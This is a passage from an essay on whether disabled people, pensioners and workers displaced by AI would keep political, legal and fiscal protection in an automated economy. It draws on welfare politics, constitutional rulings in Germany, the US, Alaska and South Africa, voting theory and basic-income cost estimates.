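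Hardly any of this depended on disabled people's value as workers. Fewer than 20% of working-age PIP recipients have a job, according to FE News' *Timms Review Deep Dive* (2026). Disabled people had votes, charities that spoke for them, and MPs who knew disability from experience. *Four disabled Labour MPs stand up to government over cuts* (Pring, 2025) reports that Marsha de Cordova, Marie Tidball and Emma Lewell voted against their own party. The rebels also benefited from the opposition of the Conservatives, who voted against the bill in the final Commons vote because it saved too little, according to Beyond the Vote (2025).

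The protection did not cover most new claimants, whose health element was cut. MPs debated an amendment to keep everyone on the £423.27 a month that existing claimants had been getting, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment Bill* (2025), but it failed. Since 6 April 2026 most new claimants have received £217.26 a month, according to CPAG, although people with severe lifelong conditions and people who are dying still get the higher rate.

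Elections protected people who already had something to lose much better than people who would need help later. Someone who will become too ill to work in 2028 usually doesn't know it yet, so they had no reason to write to an MP in 2025. If AI displaces workers, a government could similarly keep its promises to those already displaced and offer much less to the young people who come after them.

PIP itself is still in dispute. The review that the government promised the rebels ended in November 2026 and recommended keeping PIP as a cash payment to people in and out of work, without a means test. The government has accepted two smaller recommendations, on faster awards and fewer repeat assessments, and plans to publish its wider proposals in early 2027, according to DWP's *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026). In England and Wales, 4.09 million people are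 entitled to PIP, roughly twice as many as in 2019, according to Fox and Llewelyn's *Review will recommend changes to ‘rehumanise’ disability benefit, says minister*. Spending on it is likely to reach £41.5 billion in 2030–31. Andy Burnham, now prime minister, has said he "won't shy away from reforming the system", as LBC's *Process for claiming disability benefit is too 'complex' and 'dehumanising'* reported.

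### What losing work does to political life

Votes and allies are useful only if people keep taking part in politics. The most famous study of whether people do so after losing their jobs is Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel's *Marienthal* (1933), about an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. When the researchers arrived in the winter of 1931, about three quarters of the village's 478 families depended on unemployment relief.

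The villagers did less of almost everything, although the researchers had expected people with so much free time to use it, and perhaps to rebel. Loans from the workers' library fell by nearly half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Political clubs lost members. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' serious newspaper fell by 60%, while a lighter paper from the same party lost only 27%, so people weren't only trying to save money. Men walked slowly down the main street, stopped often, and could barely account for how they had spent the day. Villagers also began to report one another to the authorities for doing odd jobs while on relief, and most of these accusations proved unfounded.

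The whole community was out of work, but the villagers were also extremely poor, and their relief payments shrank and eventually ran out. Jahoda and her colleagues found that families' morale tended to fall with their income. The study therefore can't separate the effects of having nothing to do from those of hunger.

Unemployed people vote less than people with jobs, but many of them already voted less before they lost their jobs. To account for this, Patrick Emmenegger, Paul Marx and Dominik Schraff followed the same young Germans over time in *Off to a Bad Start* (2017) and found that unemployment early in adulthood held back the growth of their interest in politics. Leo Azzollini (2021) found that Europeans who had been unemployed in the past were less likely to vote, so the effect may outlast the unemployment.

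Other results are less gloomy. Sebastian Jungkunz and Paul Marx (2022) used panel data from six countries and found that people did not become more or less politically involved when their income changed, even though richer people are more involved on average. In the United States, Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky (2014) found that turnout rose where unemployment was higher. The extra voters may have been worried neighbours rather than the unemployed themselves, but a general loss of work would also worry many people.

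The economist Andrew Clark also found in 2003 that unemployment did less damage to British people's wellbeing where more of the people around them were unemployed. If nobody had a job, not having one might carry little shame. Marienthal is somewhat at odds with this, since people there still withdrew even though nearly everyone was out of work. A secure income might prevent this, as it seems to have done for American pensioners.

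### How the public decides who deserves help

The Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot identified five criteria that people use to judge deservingness, in *Who Should Get What, and Why?* (2000):

- control, meaning how far people are to blame for their situation
- need, meaning how badly off they are
- identity, meaning how much they resemble the person judging them
- attitude, meaning whether they seem grateful and cooperative
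- reciprocity, meaning what they have contributed or may contribute later

In his Dutch survey, control mattered most. In a later comparison of 23 European countries, he found that people everywhere tended to rank the old as most deserving, then sick and disabled people, then the unemployed, then immigrants. The criteria explain this ranking fairly well. Nobody chooses to grow old, and pensioners have already contributed. People often suspect the unemployed of not trying hard enough, and they see immigrants as outsiders who have not yet paid in.

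Suspicion of the unemployed seems to depend on knowing little about them. Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen (2014) found that Danes and Americans, who hold very different views about welfare, largely agreed about a particular recipient once they knew whether he was looking for work. In an economy without jobs, people would have no reason to see idleness as laziness. Most displaced workers would therefore do well on control, which is whether people are responsible for their own need. They might do worse on reciprocity, which is whether they have contributed to society, especially if they had never had a chance to work.

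Employability measurably affects how people judge strangers. Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner (2016) showed 18,000 people in 15 European countries pairs of invented asylum seekers with randomly varied characteristics. Respondents were 13 percentage points more likely to accept a doctor than someone who had been unemployed. But they were also 11 points more likely to accept a torture victim than someone with no particular vulnerability, 15 points more likely to accept someone fleeing persecution than someone seeking better economic opportunities, and 11 points less likely to accept a Muslim than a Christian.

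Economic value affected the respondents' choices about as much as suffering or religious prejudice did. They were choosing whom to let into their countries, and they may judge a fellow citizen who has lost a job quite differently. Still, few people seem to ignore usefulness altogether when they decide whom to help.

People who lose their jobs to AI may also get less sympathy than earlier victims of automation, because AI can do a good deal of the work that university graduates do. In an experiment with 3,916 Americans, Hope, Kleider and colleagues (2026) found that participants were less willing to give welfare assistance to someone with a university education than to someone without one.

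### Support for workers displaced by AI

In late 2024, 64% of people in the United States, Germany and Italy wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, according to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people and randomly showed some of them an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the technology.

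The pessimistic statement, which warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points. All three statements increased support for redistribution, even the one that promised more jobs. This might mean that simply thinking about AI makes people more favourable to redistribution, but the effects were small.

Few people acted on their concern. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% signed one when they got the link. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points, and the statements tended to bring people's views closer together. Battiston and colleagues think this may be why politicians have not made AI a major issue, since parties look for issues that divide voters and mobilize their own supporters.

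People may also want protection from AI more than income after it replaces them. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Massimo Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of AI doing the main task in their own occupation. The videos affected support for regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In an OECD survey in 27 countries, over 70% of respondents wanted more public spending on retraining and higher education (OECD, *More Effective Social Protection for Stronger Economic Growth*, 2025), though retraining helps only if there are jobs to retrain for. But an analysis summarised in IFOW's *AI, the Future of Work, and the Politics of the Welfare State* found that fear of AI was strengthening support for a universal basic income or a robot tax, among graduates as well as people with less education.

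Blame is part of what explains how people judge those who do not work. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, ran an experiment in the United States before ChatGPT's effects were visible and found that reading about automation did not increase support for government intervention. Respondents did not think automation was especially unfair to workers, and they thought firms were justified in using it. They might well object if a company moved the same jobs abroad. People can therefore regard displaced workers as blameless without thinking anybody owes them compensation.

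In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 British adults use generative AI. Those who used it liked the technology more and became more supportive of progressive social policy, but did not become more worried about their own jobs. This suggests that people can favour support for others without expecting to need it themselves, although the researchers measured opinions, not willingness to pay.

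*The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found that most Americans and Germans saw digital technology as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. When people do expect AI to replace them, their politics may shift only a little. In a survey of 1,498 British workers, *What is Work For?* (2026) found that workers with this expectation supported redistribution more if they mainly valued community or status in their jobs. The difference was only 0.12 standard deviations in the community group, and the survey can't establish whether the expectation or the support came first.

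### Who pays for people who do not work

Today's non-workers live largely on the taxes of people with jobs. The OECD counts 33 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in its member countries, up from 22 in 2000, and projects about 52 in 2050. Workers are often the children of pensioners or the parents of disabled people, and most expect to draw a pension themselves. When they vote for better support for non-workers, they are partly protecting their families and their own futures.

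If AI did nearly all the work, this arrangement would break down for two reasons. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that revenue from taxes on wages would shrink just as more people needed support. Governments could raise the money from the owners of AI instead, but those owners would have much less reason to think of the payments as insurance, because they would be rich enough to pay for their own care in old age and for the care of any disabled children.

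The treatment of pensioners and disabled people is good evidence that voters will protect people who do not work, as long as the voters see themselves or their relatives among them. It is much weaker evidence of how a small group of owners would treat a population whose risks they did not share.

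## What courts and constitutions have protected

Legal rights are meant to bind people who have no personal reason to respect them. The owners of an automated economy might never expect to be poor, but they would still have to help pay for other people's pensions if the law required it and was enforced. Human rights law also gives people rights simply for being human, so those rights don't depend on whether they are useful.

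### Rights that do not depend on work

The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Under Article 1, all people are born equal in dignity and rights. Article 22 gives everyone a right to social security "as a member of society". Article 25 gives everyone a right to an adequate standard of living, and to security in unemployment, sickness, disability, old age or any other loss of livelihood beyond their control. That security would cover people who lose their jobs to machines. Articles 17 and 21 cover property and the vote, and neither makes these rights conditional on work.

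Unlike the Declaration, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966 is a binding treaty, and more than 170 states have joined it. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it. The Covenant covers social security (Article 9); food, clothing, housing and "the continuous improvement of living conditions" (Article 11); health (Article 12); and education (Article 13).

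Some of the Covenant's other rights would lose most of their value in an economy without jobs. Article 6 covers the right to work, Article 7 fair pay, and Article 8 the right to form unions and to strike.

Under Article 2 of the Covenant, each state has to work towards these rights "to the maximum of its available resources". This gives poor states an excuse for falling short, but a state made rich by AI would have much less of one. A UN committee can only criticise a government that falls short, and it can hear individual complaints only against the minority of states that have agreed to this. The Covenant has more force when national judges use it to interpret their own constitution, as Germany's did in 2012, according to ESCR-Net's *Judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court in the proceeding 1 BvL 10/10*.

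### Germany's guaranteed minimum

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, begins by stating that human dignity is inviolable. In *Human Dignity as a Matter of Legislative Consistency in an Ideal World*, Bittner (2011) notes that the constitution's drafters were responding to the Nazi period. The Nazi government had killed patients for being unproductive. Bittner adds that the drafters did not envisage a constitutional right to state benefits. Judges developed that right later by combining Article 1, on dignity, with Article 20, which makes Germany a "social" state. Under Article 79, no majority in Parliament can amend the principles in these two articles.

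The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* (2010) held that everyone in need has a right to a minimum income, which must cover physical survival and a minimum of participation in social, cultural and political life. The case concerned the basic benefit for people without work, which had started in 2005 at €345 a month for a single adult, plus rent and heating.

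The government had based this figure on what the poorest fifth of single-person households spent, excluding households on benefits. It then made deductions for items such as furs and gliders without knowing whether households that poor bought them, and left out education. It set the rate for children under 14 at 60% of the adult rate without studying what children need, so the children's rate included nothing for schoolbooks.

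The Federal Constitutional Court gave Parliament until the end of 2010 to calculate the benefit properly. It did not order a higher benefit, because the constitution doesn't specify an amount and the judges reject the amount itself only if it is evidently insufficient. After recalculating, Parliament raised the rate for a single adult from €359 to €364 and added some help with children's schooling and activities. The ruling forced the government to justify its figures but had little effect on most adult recipients' income.

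A 2012 ruling made more difference to the people it affected. Asylum seekers can't vote in German elections, and the law restricted their right to work. Their benefits had not changed since 1993, although prices had risen by more than 30%. One plaintiff, who had lived in Germany since 2003, received €224.97 a month.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 18 July 2012* (2012) established that the guaranteed minimum is a human right that also belongs to foreigners living in Germany. The government had wanted low benefits partly to discourage migration, but the court replied that "human dignity may not be relativised by migration-policy considerations". This time the judges set an amount themselves, €336 a month for the head of a household, until Parliament passed a new law.

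Parliament can still set lower benefit rates for asylum seekers on short stays if it can show that they need less. In 2024 it extended the time that asylum seekers usually wait for ordinary benefit rates from 18 to 36 months.

This ruling counts more than any other against the obsolescence argument, because asylum seekers had no votes and very little work to withhold. But the judges depended on a government and civil service used to obeying them, and the sums were small for a country as rich as Germany.

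### Cutting the minimum

In 2019 the judges considered whether the state could take the minimum away from people who did not cooperate. A trained warehouse clerk had turned down a warehouse job because he wanted to work in sales. The job centre cut his benefit by 30%, then raised the cut to 60% after he failed to use a voucher for a trial in a sales job. After a third breach, he would have lost the whole benefit, including the money for his rent.

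The Federal Constitutional Court (2019) held that people have dignity regardless of their accomplishments, even if they can't support themselves. The state may still require them to help themselves where they can, partly because public money is limited. It may cut their benefits to enforce this, but only to get them to cooperate, not to punish them.

The judges allowed the 30% cut because some research suggested that cuts of this size made people more likely to take a job. They rejected larger cuts because the government had no convincing evidence that such cuts worked, and because people who lost everything might lose their homes and break off contact with the job centre. They also required an exception for extreme hardship, and held that a cut should generally end once the person cooperates. The Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament, noted that job centres had to cancel any cuts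 above 30% that claimants could still challenge.

The Federal Constitutional Court allowed one exception, accepting that the state may be able to stop the whole benefit when someone refuses, without good reason, a job that is actually available and would pay enough to live on. Such a person is in a similar position to someone with savings, who also doesn't need help.

On paper, the German guarantee would become stronger if the economy no longer needed people's work. The judges held that a duty that can't help someone into a job, even indirectly, is unconstitutional. If AI left hardly any jobs, the state would lose its justification for making people look for work and for cutting their benefit when they didn't. The exception for refusing a job would also stop applying as jobs disappeared. The minimum has to keep up with the country's level of development, so it should rise as machines made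 the economy richer.

Calculating the minimum could become harder, though. The method examined in 2010 relies on studying poor households that don't receive benefits. If nearly everyone lived on benefits, the government would have no such households left and would need another standard. The judges would then check that the new method was plausible and that the result was not evidently too low. A very modest income could pass that test, even in a very rich country.

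### How the 2026 reform tests the limit

Germany tightened its rules again in 2026. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Dreizehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Zweiten Buches Sozialgesetzbuch* (2026), describes rising long-term unemployment at a time when many industries lacked skilled workers. In its reasons for the bill, the government added that people on the benefit could help firms meet their need for labour. Hildebrandt supported the reform in a statement to the Bundestag's committee, arguing that those who can work should work, and that people who cooperate should get the best possible support.

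The economy's need for workers was thus a reason to pressure people on benefits, as it had once been a reason for the far harsher practice of tying serfs to the land. If firms stopped needing workers, a government would lose this motive for cutting benefits, but it might still cut them to save money.

The table compares the 2019 ruling with the rules in the Federal Employment Agency's leaflet *Wichtige Hinweise im Zusammenhang mit der Geltung des Merkblattes SGB II* (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2026). The standard benefit, now €563 a month for a single adult, does not include rent.

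| What the person did | Cut under the 2026 rules | The 2019 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Did not show enough effort to find work, or left a training course | 30% of the standard benefit for three months, or at least one month if the person cooperates | Allows 30%, except in extreme hardship, but the cut should generally end once the person cooperates |
| Refused a job that was really available | The whole standard benefit for up to two months, and for at least one | May be justified if the job would pay enough to live on |
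| Missed three appointments in a row | The whole standard benefit, and later the rent too if the person stays out of contact | Found no good evidence for cuts above 30% |

The rule on missed appointments looks hardest to defend. Legally, the state treats the person as unreachable and therefore ineligible for the benefit, so the loss of money does not count as a sanction. *Neue Grundsicherung*, an article on an advice site for claimants, suggests that the judges may look at the rule's effect and ignore the label. Attending an appointment would not have given the person money for food, as accepting a real job would have.

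Some people miss job centre appointments because they are mentally ill. A late amendment, printed in the Bundesrat's *Dreizehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Zweiten Buches Sozialgesetzbuch und anderer Gesetze* (2026), lets a job centre that sees signs of such an illness send the person for a medical or psychological examination. This may help, but a person too ill to attend an appointment may also miss the examination.

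The rule on refusing work is closer to the exception the judges allowed, but it may apply too widely. According to *Bürgergeld-Experte*, Tacheles, an organisation that advises people on benefits, warns that someone could lose the whole standard benefit by turning down a job that paid €80 a month, which is too little to live on. Tacheles also objects to the one-month minimum, which applies even if the person accepts the job straight away.

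The Left party was considering a constitutional challenge in July 2026, when most of the reform took effect, according to *Linke prüft Verfassungsklage gegen neue Grundsicherung* (2026). A quarter of the Bundestag, or 158 members, can directly ask the Constitutional Court to review a law, but *Neue Grundsicherung unter Verfassungsverdacht* notes that the Left and the Greens together have only 149. A state government could also request a review, or a lower court could refer a case. Otherwise, someone who has lost the benefit would usually have to go through the lower courts first, which could take years.

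### Benefits that people do not own

American pensioners have much weaker legal protection than their political influence might suggest. Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913, and he and his employers paid into Social Security for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, when membership was legal. It also stopped his pension under a 1954 law.

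In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled against Nestor five to four. The majority held that workers don't acquire property in their future Social Security benefits by paying contributions, partly because Congress must be able to adjust the system as conditions change. Congress had also reserved the right to amend or repeal any part of it. The Constitution still protects people from a completely arbitrary cut, but the majority thought Congress could have had a rational reason to stop paying people whom the government had deported.

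Ten years later, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court held that officials must give people a hearing before stopping their welfare payments. The ruling protects individuals from mistakes, but it does not stop Congress from lowering everyone's benefits.

A state can also protect a public fund better than it protects the income people get from it. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund, and the state may invest that money but not spend it. The state has paid residents an annual dividend from the fund's earnings since 1982, whether or not they work. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which left each resident with $1,022.

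Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto. It held that the 1976 amendment lets the state set aside royalties for the fund but does not exempt the dividend from the annual budget. The legislature therefore must approve the money each year, and the governor can veto it. The dividend has since varied between about $1,000 and $3,300.

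Anyone designing a public share in the income from AI could learn from this case. Alaskans had received a dividend for over 30 years, and many regarded it as theirs, but the constitution guaranteed only that the fund would exist. To also protect the payments, it would have had to state who was entitled to a payment and how much, and let those people sue for it.

### A right to housing in South Africa

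South Africa's 1996 constitution gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing, which the state must fulfil over time within its available resources. In 1999 about 900 people, more than half of them children, had left a flooded, overcrowded settlement and were living in shacks on private land near Cape Town. Officials evicted them and bulldozed and burned their homes. The group moved to a sports field, where plastic sheets gave them little shelter from the winter rain.

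In *Government of the Republic of South Africa v. Grootboom* (2000), the Constitutional Court held that the government's housing programme was unreasonable because it made no provision for people in desperate need. The judges did not order the government to give houses to Irene Grootboom and the others who had sued, and they declined to define a minimum that everybody could claim immediately. They asked the Human Rights Commission to monitor what the government did next.

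The ruling led the government to set up an emergency housing programme a few years later, but progress was slow, and Grootboom was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

The same court had a much faster effect in 2002, when it ordered the government to make nevirapine available in public hospitals. The drug reduces the risk that a mother will pass HIV to her baby at birth. The Treatment Action Campaign, which brought the case, had thousands of members and organised marches and civil disobedience. The Grootboom group had lawyers but no national movement behind it. Organisation was only part of the reason for the difference, though. The drug was also much easier to supply than housing, because its manufacturer had offered it free for five years.

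The comparison with the forced removals under apartheid is more encouraging. After apartheid ended, poor black South Africans could challenge an eviction under a constitution that recognised them as equals, even though many had no job. They also had the vote, and their party was in government.

### Whether written rights change what governments do

The legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg have used data on most of the world's constitutions to test whether constitutional rights usually make a difference, which a few famous rulings can't show. In *Rights without Resources* (2017), they found no significant or meaningful increase in government spending on education and health care after constitutions recognised a right to them.

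Spending is an imperfect measure of a social right's effect, because a court might make a government spend the same money more fairly or stop it from cutting a service. Chilton and Versteeg's result suggests that adding a social right to a constitution is unlikely to do much by itself. It does not directly test the German case, because they studied rights that constitutions state explicitly, whereas German judges derived the right to a minimum income from general articles about dignity and the social state.

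*Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016) separates rights that people exercise through organisations from rights that they can exercise alone. Constitutional rights to form unions and political parties, and to practise a religion, were associated with better protection in practice, but individual rights such as free expression and free movement were not.

Chilton and Versteeg's explanation is that a union, party or church has members, money and a strong interest in defending the right that lets it exist. A person whom the police stop from speaking may have nobody to organise a response. The statistics can't entirely rule out that countries with strong unions were more likely to put union rights in their constitutions. In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Chilton and Versteeg also warn that organisations may only slow down a government determined to repress them.

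This is a problem for social rights in an economy without work. Poor and unemployed people seldom have large organisations of their own, and unions and political parties have often campaigned for them. Unions would be far weaker without jobs. Churches and parties could survive, but they wouldn't necessarily have a reason to put other people's incomes first.

### Who makes a government obey

Judges can't enforce their own rulings. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. President Jackson did nothing to make the state respect that principle, and the removal of the Cherokees went ahead.

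Governments can also change who the judges are. In 1952 South Africa's highest court struck down the government's first attempt to take Coloured men off the common voters' roll. The government then appointed extra judges and tried again in 1956, and the larger court upheld the new law.

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast explained why rulers nevertheless often obey constitutions. In his model, a ruler needs the support of some citizens but can get away with violating one group's rights if the others do nothing. People often disagree about what counts as a violation, which makes it hard for them to resist together. A constitution helps by setting limits that everyone can recognise, so that groups can defend one another when the ruler exceeds those limits.

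In Weingast's account, legal rights are more useful than critics of "paper rights" suggest, but he assumes that citizens can hurt the ruler by withdrawing their support. Citizens who have lost this leverage may all agree that the government has broken the constitution and still be unable to do anything about it. So rights could help people stay protected while they have some leverage, but might not protect them once they lose it.

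The officials who carry out the law are a further restraint. Before the 2019 ruling, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court heard that job centre staff sometimes broke the law by not imposing benefit cuts they thought inappropriate. A government that wanted to defy the judges would likewise need many officials to cooperate. But people can also use their discretion to do harm, as the German hospital directors did when they went on killing patients after the gassings stopped.

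Automation could remove this restraint without anyone intending to weaken people's rights. Hügelland-Täler (2026), a German local authority, lists automating administrative procedures among the aims of the 2026 reform. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the danger. From 2015 the government used an automated system to estimate people's fortnightly earnings from their annual income, and demanded repayment when the estimate differed from what they had reported. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, and did not abandon the method until 2019.

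Australians eventually won because they could still go to court and because the government accepted that it had to repay them. Legal aid lawyers brought the test cases, while journalists, campaigners and opposition politicians kept up the pressure. The automated system had quickly applied an illegal decision to many cases, but people outside the system could still force the government to reverse it.

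Automated officials could follow court orders more faithfully than people do. A system built to stop a benefit only for a valid legal reason would be free of prejudice and fatigue. But somebody has to be able to change its instructions when the law changes. If a minister controls those instructions, he can defy a ruling with the help of a few technicians. The system would protect people only if judges or some other independent body could inspect it and block unlawful changes, and the minister could not replace it.

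Judges might remain human, as Restrepo's model allows, and people could still bring cases. Some of the groups that help them don't depend on their members' work. Sanktionsfrei, a German organisation, gives people free legal help against benefit cuts and sometimes replaces the money they have lost. But it relies on donations. If most people lived on a basic public income, they would have less to give, and a campaign for their rights might need money from the owners of AI or from the government it was trying to restrain.

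## Scenarios for elections and redistribution when AI does most of the work

Judges need other people to make a government obey them, and in a democracy those people are ultimately the voters. Voters might also make up for lost wages by electing a party that taxes the owners of AI. If AI did most of the work, most voters would gain from such a tax, so a party that promised it should win elections. This argument assumes that votes still decide who governs, but it doesn't depend on the owners' kindness or on anyone's ability to revolt.

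### Why most voters would want redistribution

The economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard set out the standard theory in 1981. In a simple version, the government taxes all income at a single rate, t, and shares the proceeds equally. The tax also wastes some income, because people work less or hide what they earn. If the waste comes to t²/2 of all income, each voter ends up with:

(1 − t) × own income + (t − t²/2) × average income

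The best tax rate for any voter is then 1 − (own income ÷ average income). A middle voter who earns 80% of the average wants a 20% tax. If AI cut that voter's earnings to 5% of the average, the best rate would be 95%. The voter would then have about half the average income, ten times as much as without the tax, even though the tax wasted 45% of all income.

Real electorates are less predictable, and democracies often redistribute much less than the theory implies. One reason may be that many voters hope to earn more later, but that hope would fade if there were hardly any jobs.

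Goldstein and Salib add that, unlike the unemployed today, people without wages would not be a small minority who had to win over everyone else. They also think redistribution would answer Kulveit and colleagues' worry that markets will gradually stop serving people. If people received a large share of the income, they would still be the economy's main customers, and companies would compete to please them even if AI produced everything.

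Goldstein and Salib argue that voters could easily seize or regulate a single dominant AI company, though they accept that the economy would grow more slowly as a result. This is not quite the same as claiming that the industry would be easy to tax. They think a democracy could sustain such policies as long as a small minority of voters produced most of the output, and they cite the high tax rates that liberal societies have kept on their highest earners. The American record is mixed, since the top rate is now far below its wartime level.

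### What a basic income would cost

Paying $20,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $6.8 trillion. That is nearly as much as the federal government spent in 2025, and about 21% of the country's annual output of roughly $32 trillion. Each person would receive about a quarter more than the official poverty line for someone living alone. If the economy were ten times larger, the same payments would take 2.1% of output.

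The economy could take a long time to grow that much. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), suggests that AI might make growth of 10–20% a year possible. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has an interest in high expectations. The economy would become ten times larger in about 13 years at 20% a year, 24 years at 10%, and 116 years at 2%, a more familiar rate. If people lost their wages early in this period, they would need support while it was still expensive.

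David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that he expects most goods and services to become much cheaper at first, and that people may live comfortably for a long time. He sees the danger coming later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. Each acre that people use for homes or food could then support a great deal of valuable computing instead, so keeping it for people would become increasingly expensive. Duvenaud imagines that a government might come to see a family's use of an acre as "criminally decadent".

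A hypothetical budget shows how this could make people poorer even as most things became cheaper. Suppose someone spends $12,000 of their $20,000 on housing, food and energy, and $8,000 on everything else. If the necessities triple in price and everything else becomes 90% cheaper, the same purchases would cost $36,800. The table shows what share of total output each payment would take, ignoring population growth and general inflation.

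| Size of the American economy | Years to reach it at 10% growth | Cost of $20,000 each | Cost of $36,800 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 trillion | 0 | 21% | 39% |
| $64 trillion | 7 | 11% | 20% |
| $320 trillion | 24 | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Even the larger payment would be affordable in the largest economy, but the government would have to increase it as necessities became more expensive. A payment tied to average prices might not rise at all, because most things would be getting cheaper. A tax on land would help, because its revenue would grow as machines pushed up land prices, and nobody can move land abroad.

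A low cost doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for welfare. In 2024 rich donor countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in foreign aid, and only four met the 0.7% target that the United Nations set in 1970. The United States gave about 0.22% and closed its main aid agency the following year. Donors do give some aid, but much less than they could easily afford. People in poor countries can't vote in American elections, so the aid they receive shows what people might expect if they lost their political influence as well as their wages.

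A fixed payment would also fall far behind as the economy grew. In a $320 trillion economy, output would average about $940,000 a person, and a $20,000 payment would be about 2% of that. If the payment instead kept its current share of output, each person would get $200,000. Voters would probably still argue about that difference even when everyone had enough to eat.

Duvenaud thinks such arguments could make people less tolerant of one another. When people earn their own living, one person's success rarely leaves anyone else much worse off. If everyone depends on a fixed public budget, each group has a reason to argue that other groups deserve less, and the government has to decide whose way of life to subsidise. He accepts that this reasoning would not apply if people could persuade the government to pay everyone more. Paying everyone the same amount would also avoid much of the problem,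 because the government would not have to compare people's merits.

### How owners and rival states could resist

Suppose 1,000 people owned most of the AI industry and paid the whole $6.8 trillion. Each would save an average of $6.8 billion a year by defeating the tax, so even an enormous lobbying campaign could pay for itself. But voters would have an unusually strong reason to resist, because a basic income might be nearly all that a household lived on. By comparison, a tariff that helps a few sugar companies costs each household a few dollars, and most people never notice it.

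Researchers disagree about how often the rich prevail over the majority. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed American policies with surveys of what people at different incomes wanted. After accounting for the views of the rich and organised interest groups, they found that ordinary citizens' views made almost no difference to which policies the government adopted. Other researchers later found that rich and middle-income people had agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed. These later findings offer less reassurance about an economy without work, where owners and everyone else would disagree about the largest item in the budget.

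AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics, but they do not all want the same policies. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from technology investors and executives. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei promises substantial money from Anthropic to support its proposals on testing AI models and on job losses.

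People who lose their jobs to AI may find it harder to organise than factory workers did. A writer in The New Republic argues that programmers, lawyers and analysts have rarely thought of themselves as workers with common interests, and may lose their jobs before they begin to. As companies stop hiring beginners, each profession would also have fewer members to defend it. This would reduce workers' power in unions more than their power in elections, since people can vote for the same party without belonging to the same profession.

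Owners could also move their profits abroad. Irwin, Wu and Barez point out that multinational companies already transfer ownership of software and other digital assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. The rest of the company then pays those subsidiaries to use the assets, which moves the profit to the low-tax countries. A data centre or a power station is much harder to move, though a company can build the next one elsewhere.

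Governments can cooperate to stop this, but powerful countries may protect their own companies. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules for enforcing that minimum, after members of Congress threatened retaliatory taxes. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the countries that most need such an agreement may have little power to get one.

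Even if the government could tax only a small share of output, a large enough economy might still fund a basic income. Suppose owners would move abroad if the government took more than 10% of output from them. In a $320 trillion economy, taking 10% would raise $32 trillion, nearly five times the cost of giving everyone $20,000. In today's economy, it would raise less than half that cost.

The pressure from competition between states similarly depends on the size of the payment. Drago and Laine worry that any state that taxes AI to pay its people could fall behind states that do not. For illustration, suppose two countries each invest 40% of their output and grow by 15% a year, and that growth rises in proportion to investment. One then pays its people 2% of output by cutting other consumption, so its investment stays at 40%, while the other invests an extra 2%. After 20 years, the second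 economy is about 14% larger. If the figure is 20% instead, it is about three and a half times as large. A state could probably survive the smaller gap, especially if it had allies, but the larger one might leave it unable to resist its rival. The fear of competition therefore makes most sense early on, when supporting people would still take a large share of output.

Drago and Laine conclude that better institutions would not last on their own, because governments and companies would still have an incentive to neglect people. The underlying idea is that democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value", a phrase Butterick quotes in *Extinction-level capitalism*. Drago and Laine therefore want to keep people useful for as long as possible. They favour AI tools that help people do their jobs over systems that replace them, and AI agents that each work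 for one person, who would receive the income and pay the tax.

They admit that people can't stay competitive forever. Staying competitive for longer would give people time to acquire assets and strengthen their institutions before their work lost its value. But their plan eventually relies on ownership and democracy too, and they doubt these would last on their own. The delay could still help if the economy grew quickly in the meantime, since supporting everyone would then take a smaller share of output.

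### A powerful few or nobody at all

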